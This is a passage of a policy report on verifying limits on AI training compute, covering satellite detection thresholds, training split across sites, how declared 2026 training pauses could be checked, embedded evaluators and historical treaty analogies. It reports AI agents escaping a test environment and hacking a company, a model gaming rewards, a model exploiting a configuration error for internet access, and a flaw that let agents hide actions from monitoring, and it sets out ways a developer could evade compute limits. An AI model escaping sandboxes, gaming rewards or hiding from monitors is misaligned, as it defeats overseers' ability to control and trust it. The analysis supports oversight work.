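|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 150 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,500 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 146,000 | 40,000 |

Satellite searches work fairly well down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just below that size could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so outside detection can't enforce a limit below that amount by itself. Of the four proposed treaties that limit total FLOP, two set the limit far below this amount, at 10^24 and 10^25, and two set it above, at 10^27.

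The margin at 10^27 FLOP exists only if nobody deliberately hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out disguised sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 40,000 would be enough to exceed the limit in a year.

Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, which a violator can't evade by running fewer chips for longer. In 8-bit arithmetic, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is about 50,000 H100s, enough for satellites to find. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100s, which is probably too few for satellites to find. Both proposals and the MIRI draft also require licences or monitoring for much smaller clusters, between 16 and about 500 H100s. Nobody could find those from the outside, so these requirements would depend on owners coming forward or on a register of chips.

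### How much rests on one classifier

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which missed all four sites below 10 MW in its sample. But a classifier that can find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Its perfect score on larger sites doesn't rule out misses either, since even a classifier that found 20 out of 20 could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

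The sample also consisted of data centers that Clymer already knew about. They were probably easier to find than the sites a treaty's inspectors would worry about, because somebody had recorded them and their owners had no reason to disguise them.

Some evidence for the figure doesn't depend on Clymer. Large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so sites stop having the most distinctive equipment at roughly the size where his program failed. This evidence has a weakness too, because much larger sites, including Abilene, were built with air-cooled chillers, and an operator who wanted to avoid notice at 10 MW could do the same.

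The error could also run in the other direction, because Clymer's program used only images, whereas an intelligence agency would combine them with electricity records, sales records and informants. The true detection limit for an ordinary, undisguised site is plausibly between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents for a determined government with good records. Even if it were 1,000, a government could not enforce the limits of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by searching.

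Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling of a million untraceable chips is also doubtful, because ownership data mostly follow sales. If a company in Singapore buys chips openly and passes them on secretly, the records still list a known buyer. The ceiling could be too low, and the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is already above it.

### Training split across many sites

A developer can get around a limit on cluster size by splitting one training run across several sites. The obstacle is communication between the sites, because the chips normally combine their results after every step. In December 2023, Google reported training Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers, which showed that a company with an excellent private network can do this.

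Training over slow links needs a different method, such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange and average their changes. In tests on small models with eight groups of chips, this cut communication by a factor of about 500 without making the models worse.

The company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, which it released in November 2024. The model had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing and lost about 17% to communication over the links. When all the machines were in the United States, the loss was 4%. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported a model of 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants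 connected over the ordinary internet.

These runs are small by the standards of compute governance. By the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10^23. The larger of these is about 1/200 of 10^26. If compute kept growing at the pace between these two runs, public projects of this kind wouldn't reach 10^26 until about 2029, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

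A government or a rich company could move faster because it has more chips and can lay better cables, and the loss of efficiency wouldn't deter it. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 15,000 H100s in one place. INTELLECT-1's 17% efficiency loss would raise that to about 18,000, which fit into 18 buildings of 1,000 chips, each with as much cooling as a large hotel. The main uncertainty is whether the method still works with more than 150 times as many chips as Prime Intellect used, when faults are frequent and each site has to keep up with the others.

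The quick measures can track a training run split across sites only if the developer isn't hiding it. When an American company trains across three of its own campuses, its quarterly reports list the same owner, so an official can add them up. Runs split among several rented providers are harder to track. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, programs that recognise training become less accurate when a run is spread this way. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that each provider should count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Customers could get around this by using more providers unless one office received all the counts.

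### Fixed thresholds lose their grip

As training takes less compute, a rule gets closer to the point where searches can no longer find the clusters it covers. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, then in 18 months an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP now will take 2.5 × 10^26, which a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can do in a year. The denser chips that Epoch projects for 2028 would shorten the 18 months to a little over a year.

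The growth of inference weakens thresholds based on computing speed. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times, because running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. A customer whose chips improved at the average rate could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier with the same rented TPP.

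### Whether covering the leaders is enough

Under short timelines, the gaps may matter less than the table suggests. If the main danger is that a company automates AI research and then loses control of the result, only a few companies are likely to get there first. OpenAI alone had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as all Chinese companies owned together, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 is about 0.6% of OpenAI's total. Its owner might repeat work OpenAI did two years ago but couldn't compete with OpenAI's current work.

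China is also unlikely to close the gap with its own chips in that time. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The leading American developers are taking a growing share of the total. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In Epoch's example, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Reports from seven operators and disclosures from five developers would then cover most of the activity that matters, without anyone having to find hidden data centers.

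This argument fails if the ability spreads soon after the leaders reach it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Once an open model has the ability, a small hidden cluster can run it or train it further, and the empty cells in the table matter most.

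The importance of a four-month lag depends on how much computing power the dangerous ability requires. Automating research takes many copies of a model working at once, and experiments for them to run, so a company with a million chips would keep a large advantage over one with a thousand, even with the same model. Helping someone make a biological weapon might take a single copy. Covering only the leading companies is therefore a reasonable plan against the dangers of automated research but a poor one against biological weapons.

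The lag also comes from a period when the leaders were going as fast as they could. If a rule held back only the five American developers, the open developers would catch up in about four months at their current pace. They might also slow down if much of their progress comes from imitating the leaders' models. Until someone measures how much of it does, a government can't assume that restraining the leaders would restrain the rest.

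## Checking a declared pause or slowdown in training

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, held back some of their training for a few weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had got into real computer systems during badly configured tests. Both pauses were voluntary, so they are a test of how much outsiders can confirm about a slowdown today.

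### What the two companies stopped

Most of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, and only some of it.

| What stopped | How long | When the company announced that it had resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, exact dates not given | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 1 September |
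| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | "Several weeks" | 31 August, with some still on hold |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs continued during the August pause while the largest one was on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the model the company released on 3 September, says that it was still holding back some smaller experiments when it restarted the large run.

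Anthropic's pause applied to certain "environments", the practice tasks and scoring systems that a model learns from. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two earlier slowdowns. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

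OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. For those 22 days, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still on.

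Outsiders could confirm almost none of this. OpenAI's August and September posts don't give the size of the paused runs or name anyone outside the company who checked that they had stopped. Anthropic gave even less detail, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on its post, guesses that Anthropic's pause was smaller than OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of a related decision to delay its new model, but the official didn't claim that anyone had checked.

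Stopping the use of a finished model is much easier to confirm than a pause in training, because customers can see when a model is unavailable but not when a training run stops. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Both companies were probably telling the truth. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents, delayed the companies' research and won no concession from a competitor, so neither company had much to gain by inventing one. A company would have much more reason to cheat if it had promised to pause in exchange for a rival's pause.

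### What the proposals would need someone to verify

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma among AI companies. Each would gain by training while the others stopped, so each has reason not to stop alone. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026.

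In June, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026). It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed in 2023 that if a developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the developer should stop certain work and the other participants should stop related work until safety thresholds were met. In one version, a single auditor would test everyone's models and learn which had failed, but someone would still have to check that the other companies had stopped.

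On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a pause, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the request as preparation for future coordination. The letter therefore contains nothing to verify yet. Checking a limit on automated research would require figures like those in the quarterly reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

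Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators could largely check this step themselves, since they would know what they weren't allowed to see. The industry would then coordinate its pace, which requires each company to know what its competitors are training. The last step is global cooperation, which requires governments to know what foreign developers are training.

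The United States and China agreed that month to a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US announcement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits training, so neither requires verification of compute. If the talks ever produced a limit on training, it would be the hardest of these promises to check.

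### A three-month promise

Suppose a developer declares that it will not run any training above 10^26 FLOP from 1 January to 31 March 2027. It has 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on one campus, equivalent to about 255,000 H100s. That is a realistic size, since OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 chips to train its latest model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

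At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the campus could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the 90 days, sixteen times the limit. The developer could break its promise in under six days using every chip, or over the full three months using about 6,400 of them. Anyone checking the promise therefore has to account for the use of even a small fraction of the chips.

The wording of the promise could also leave loopholes. If "training run" meant only pre-training, the developer could do unlimited reinforcement learning. It could also stop a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, rename the model and continue. A better promise would cap the total compute used for any one model and its successors during the quarter, including compute used to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

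**Power data** would show that the campus was busy, but a reading of 250 MW in February would fit an honest pause as well as a broken one. With the power ratios that Epoch AI found at Abilene, the campus would draw about 295 MW at full load, and a forbidden run on 6,400 chips would account for about 19 MW of that. Because the chips are expensive, a developer that stops a large run would probably use them to serve customers or run experiments, and chips answering users' questions also draw a lot of power.

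Fast power readings could help detect a training run if most of the campus were training one model, because thousands of chips then start and stop together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts in power use while training Llama 3. But a run on 6% of the chips would be hard to detect, and operators can smooth the swings. Power readings would confirm a declared pause or slowdown only if the developer switched most of its machines off.

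**Cloud records** could confirm the chip count and the hours if the developer rented the campus, but that would prove only that it could have broken its promise. The provider could make the promise easier to check by dividing the campus into groups of 2,500 chips with very slow links between them. The developer could still serve its users, but no group could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even at peak 8-bit speed. The provider's network map would then be good evidence that nobody had done a large pre-training run. It would be weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because many groups could generate answers for one model. If the developer owned the campus, no outside company would have such a map.

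Chip telemetry can usually distinguish ordinary training from inference. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026, because much of that computation is inference. Chip readings also can't distinguish a high-risk practice task from a harmless one, or a model meant for release from an experiment. A limit set in FLOP is easier to check than the promises the companies made.

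**Staff reports** are more useful when more people know about a run. If 50 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. At 0.5% each, it would be about 22%. But employees don't decide independently, and one well-publicized dismissal can make all of them less willing to talk.

In one such case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected a leak about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, who denies being the source of any leak to the press. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising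 safety concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The published evidence doesn't settle who is right, and none of the three alleged that OpenAI had broken a pause. But one of them, Tomek Korbak, says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, staff reports have become a weaker check, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A pause agreement could go further and name an office where any employee may report compute use.

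### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

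An evaluator with this access would be the best single check on the three-month promise. The evaluator could add up the chip-hours for each model from the company's job logs, then compare the total for all jobs with the cloud provider's bill. A large gap would suggest that jobs are missing from the logs. Without the model designs, METR might not know the number of weights and so might be unable to estimate FLOP from the model's size, but the chip-hours would be enough.

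Developers would probably rather give evaluators access to their compute figures than publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute as commercially sensitive information that the company can't make public, and offers evaluators access instead. METR could report, without revealing much about any model, that none had received more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them.

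The evaluators still depend on the company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. But bank inspectors work for a government and a bank can't remove them, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but relies on companies for access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*.

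OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months, and METR's first assessment covers misbehavior in one large reinforcement learning run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

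These terms would be poorly suited to checking a pause. Studying one run in depth doesn't show that no other run took place. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee reported a secret run that OpenAI refused to confirm and Apollo couldn't establish independently, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

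Company logs may also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to management. In an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes. An evaluator should therefore compare the logs with records that agents inside the company can't reach, such as the provider's bill.

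### American companies and rival states

These checks are most useful when the companies making the promise are under the same government. If several American developers agreed to the three-month limit, a court could compel them to produce records, and a company that lied in a binding agreement could be sued. One evaluator could work inside all of them and compare its findings. The companies would need to be careful about competition law, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can be illegal. That is presumably why Anthropic says it wants a mechanism for coordinated pacing that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

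Suppose instead that a Chinese developer makes the promise to Washington. Its cloud provider, power company and staff are subject to Beijing, which could order them to give false figures. An employee who reported a violation abroad would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets. Washington would reasonably give little weight to reports from these companies and staff, and Beijing would have similar doubts about reports from Microsoft or from a nonprofit that American developers invited in.

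The two countries could still agree to shut down named data centers completely, and each could check by satellite whether the other's cooling fans are turning. Stopping training this way would also cut off people who use those sites for other work, and it wouldn't cover sites that nobody had named. About 16,000 H100-equivalents could break the limit in 90 days, and outside observers can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of that size.

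To keep the data centers running during a pause, the two governments would need inspectors or some neutral way to re-run samples of each other's work. Neither the inspectors nor the re-run method could be ready for a pause beginning in January 2027. American companies could rely on a later audit, because a court could still penalize a violation discovered that summer. But if a government discovered a rival's secret training run that late, the rival might already have used the resulting model to speed up its research.

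## Whether stopgap rules lead to lasting verification or displace it

Washington and Beijing do not yet have a reliable way to check each other's promises about AI training. People who want one disagree about whether passing weaker rules now helps or hinders its development.

### The case that stopgaps build

Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He notes that regulators would have to know who can develop advanced AI before they could enforce a ban, and that a modest law can start that monitoring. He also expects safety-test disclosure and whistleblower protection to reveal frightening AI behavior, which could win support for stricter laws. He is less sure about requiring notice of large training runs, because a government with no power to restrict training can't do much with the notice.

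Scher and colleagues build this sequence into their treaty plan. Before limiting any training, governments would track chips and pay for early work on verification. They would then share enough information that neither side mistakes rapid AI progress for attack preparations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases, starting with tests of new models by national AI institutes and ending with trial audits of data centers. The audits would check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips, so the chips would need those features by then.

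Petrie and colleagues hoped that commercial demand and export rules would lead to their tamper-proof enclosures. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made some foreign data centers meet extensive security requirements, rewarding makers of more secure chips. BIS abandoned the rule a month after Petrie and colleagues published, which shows the risk of planning a lasting regime around temporary rules.

Some supporters of modest laws don't want a strict regime. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, praises SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* because the law's disclosures give the state data to address risks as they emerge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats state laws as trials that could speed up a national law. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) finds it puzzling that writers who expect AI to cause large-scale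 disasters so often oppose the targeted bills that have been proposed.

### The case that stopgaps displace

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a weak federal law could be as harmful as none. They fear a law that requires basic disclosure, stops states from going further and lets companies claim to be regulated while carrying on as before. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting mild versions of it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits and consultation.

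That example shows that a company can prefer a weak law, but not that Washington would otherwise have passed a ban. The argument about federal pre-emption is stronger because it doesn't depend on changes in political will. If Congress passes a weak rule that forbids stricter state laws, it displaces them directly.

Dickens acknowledges two other drawbacks. Campaigners who work on weak rules have less time for strong ones, although endorsing a bill with no competing proposal takes them little time. Politicians may also feel "regulation fatigue" and ask why they need more rules when they already have some. Petrie and colleagues worry about outdated rules piling up, which is partly why they want rules that officials can update on the chips themselves.

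*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a game between a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it. Weak safety rules for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, presumably because the creator leaves more of the safety work to them. Stronger rules that cover both can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other's effort. This is a reason for caution about rules that cover cloud customers but leave out the largest developers, though the model doesn't address whether weak rules delay strong ones.

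### What evidence would separate them

Dickens found cases in which strong rules followed weak ones and cases in which they didn't. These examples alone settle little, since a change in public attitudes could have caused both the weak rule and the strong one. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and the experiments tested individuals, who behave differently from legislatures.

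What happened after a stopgap rule passed can help show whether it led to lasting verification or displaced it. If it led to lasting verification, we would expect the later regime to employ the same people, use the same forms or rely on court rulings that the stopgap produced. If it displaced lasting verification, we would expect opponents to have cited the stopgap when arguing against a stricter rule, and public pressure to have fallen after the stopgap passed. Displacement also requires that the stricter rule had a real chance of passing at the time.

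### The test ban of 1963

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Governments then argued for five years about inspecting the doubtful cases. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), President Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five inspections a year, while the Soviets offered two or three at most. In Moscow in July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused to allow any. Within ten days the negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which could be enforced without inspections.

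Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the treaty's partial ban weakened pressure for a full one. It ended most radioactive fallout, the most visible and feared part of the arms race. Kennedy had also won the military's support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over 30 years.

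Technical problems explain only the first few years of the delay. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments didn't finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996. It still isn't in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

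This is good evidence of displacement, but the partial ban didn't displace a full ban in July 1963, because Khrushchev had already ruled out the inspections that Washington required. The displacement came a few years later, when governments could have checked a full ban but felt less pressure to agree on one. The partial ban also did some good. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

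The later verification system came mostly from research and a standing group of experts. Very little of it came from the 1963 treaty, which needed no inspectors or shared data. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in 1976, after two young Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never produce results. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by a member of the group, describes three worldwide trials of data exchange, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The third was a prototype of the international data center for the later test ban treaty. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna), the scientist Frode Ringdal was the group's secretary for all of its 20 years and then worked on that treaty's verification until 2016.

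AI training differs from nuclear testing in two ways that weaken the comparison. Instruments on the other side of the world can detect an underground explosion but not a training run. The 1963 treaty also stopped something people feared, while the quick measures for compute mostly collect information and so are less likely to make the public feel safe. A voluntary pause that looked like an end to dangerous training would be a closer parallel to the treaty.

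### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA began work in 1957, and its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only smaller reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly widened the agency's role by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In practice, inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments declared.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at a site the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited regularly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that in 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. The approval came 40 years after the agency's founding but only six years after the discovery in Iraq.

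Early nuclear safeguards helped build the later regime. The Additional Protocol adds to a country's existing safeguards agreement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had trained inspectors and methods of accounting for nuclear material. But for decades the weaker rules left a gap that a determined government could use. Operator reports and location checks for AI chips have the same gap, since they work best on declared chips. Countries can still refuse the Additional Protocol. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the agency depends for enforcement on the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can protect an ally.

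The same paper explains where the comparison with AI fails. An inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but testing what an AI model can do requires an evaluator about as capable as the developer. This objection applies less to compute rules than to capability tests, because counting chips takes little expertise. The time the agency needed is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that similar institutions for AI might take "years or decades". Critics covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also doubt that institutions can keep up with AI.

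### Bank customer checks

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks and civil liberties groups sued, and in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the main requirements. Many banks then neglected them until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report more than $1 billion in cash transfers. Congress made money laundering a crime the following year, and in 1990 the Treasury set up an office, FinCEN, to analyze the reports.

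None of this made full customer checks politically possible. When regulators proposed a know-your-customer rule in December 1998, they received more than 200,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and withdrew it within four months. Congress ordered identity checks within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and banks had to comply from October 2003.

The reporting forms, the 1974 ruling, FinCEN and the banks' own compliance departments all carried over. Objections in 1999 were mainly about privacy, and there is little sign that the older reports displaced the newer checks. The old rules didn't cause the new ones either, since Congress changed its mind only after an attack. The old rules probably made the new ones easier to write and enforce, but even with three decades of practice, banks had two years to prepare after the attack. A government that waits for an AI disaster before starting on customer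 checks could therefore use up most of the three years that quick measures are supposed to take.

The comparison fails, as *Hardware-Level Governance* points out, for developers that own their chips, because they have no equivalent of a bank.

### What survived the 2023 order

Biden's October 2023 executive order is the closest the United States has come to a stopgap for overseeing compute. The reports it required stopped when the order ended. Nobody challenged them in court, so they produced no ruling like the one that protected the bank reports. The proposed rule on quarterly reporting is still a usable draft, and BIS presumably still has the companies' answers.

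The Commerce Department's testing institute, whose agreements with developers were voluntary, lasted better. So did the figure of 10^26 FLOP, which California, New York and Illinois all adopted. Georgetown MDI calls the Californian law the first American statute to focus explicitly on catastrophic risk from advanced models. A common figure is convenient for companies that operate in all three states, but as algorithms improve, it can stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply.

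### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published the following June, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to shape SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

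The veto of SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 pass. The governor would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested, and lawmakers had learned from SB 1047 which duties he would reject. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. But New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025 without an earlier defeat, so California might have passed something like SB 53 anyway. In the process, California lawmakers gave up the stricter parts of SB 1047, including the requirement that cloud providers check large customers, which none of the three state laws contains.

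Later state laws support both sides. New York cut its law back to match California's SB 53, so SB 53 limited what New York required. Illinois used SB 53 as a model and added audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned against making it the national rule, partly because it gives officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

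### Records made for competition with China

The checks under the Remote Access Rule are producing records, but most aren't the ones a safety regulator would need. According to an article in the National Law Review, sellers have to learn who owns a foreign data center's customers and how much compute the data center provides to restricted companies. Nobody has to record what a customer trained, how many FLOP it used or whether anyone tested the model, and the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. A regulator with access to every file could learn that a Chinese-owned firm had rented 20 million TPP in Johor, but would find nothing about an American developer training in Texas.

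Access would also be a problem, because most of the records stay with sellers and data centers until BIS requests them, and export law generally keeps licensing information confidential. The rule's monthly reports on chip shipments are probably the most useful for oversight, since BIS receives them automatically and they cover some of the hyperscalers' foreign sites.

The methods that companies develop under stopgap rules may be worth more than the records they keep. Data centers are learning to trace a customer's ultimate parent, which a domestic rule would also need. The TPP unit outlasted the Diffusion Rule, and BIS now uses it for rented compute. But in its May 2025 guidance, BIS used megawatts instead, telling exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 MW, so files that a company assembled under that guidance may not contain the TPP figures it needs now.

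The China focus could also make a later agreement with Beijing harder. Dickens calls export controls "the closest thing to free win" because both safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress like them. A reader who replied to him thinks the controls damage the prospects for international cooperation. That objection matters for any regime that needs Chinese consent, because an official in Beijing who has seen customer checks used only to keep chips from China has little reason to accept them as a safety measure.

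### What the new Congress plans

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans many bills on AI systems and data centers. McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told NPR he wants to ban superintelligent AI. Lau and colleagues also describe a new bipartisan AI safety caucus in the House, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

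Trump can veto any of this. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* as a reason to pass light-touch rules. The next federal AI law, if there is one, is therefore likely to be a stopgap, and its effect on the states will depend on its pre-emption clause.

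Few of the announced plans would help verify compute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data center costs, safety rules for leading models, jobs and chip exports among the priorities. Senator Mark Warner's data center bill would require disclosure of energy and water use. Chip reporting by large American operators has received little attention, although it would cost less than most of these ideas.

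The White House Accord will be a good test of whether stopgap rules displace lasting verification. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encourages companies to police themselves, while Senator Elizabeth Warren cites Nvidia's recent scandal as proof that they can't. So far the accord hasn't reduced demand for a law. If Trump vetoes mandatory audits because the companies have already promised audits, the accord will have displaced a stronger rule.

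### Keeping stopgaps open to change

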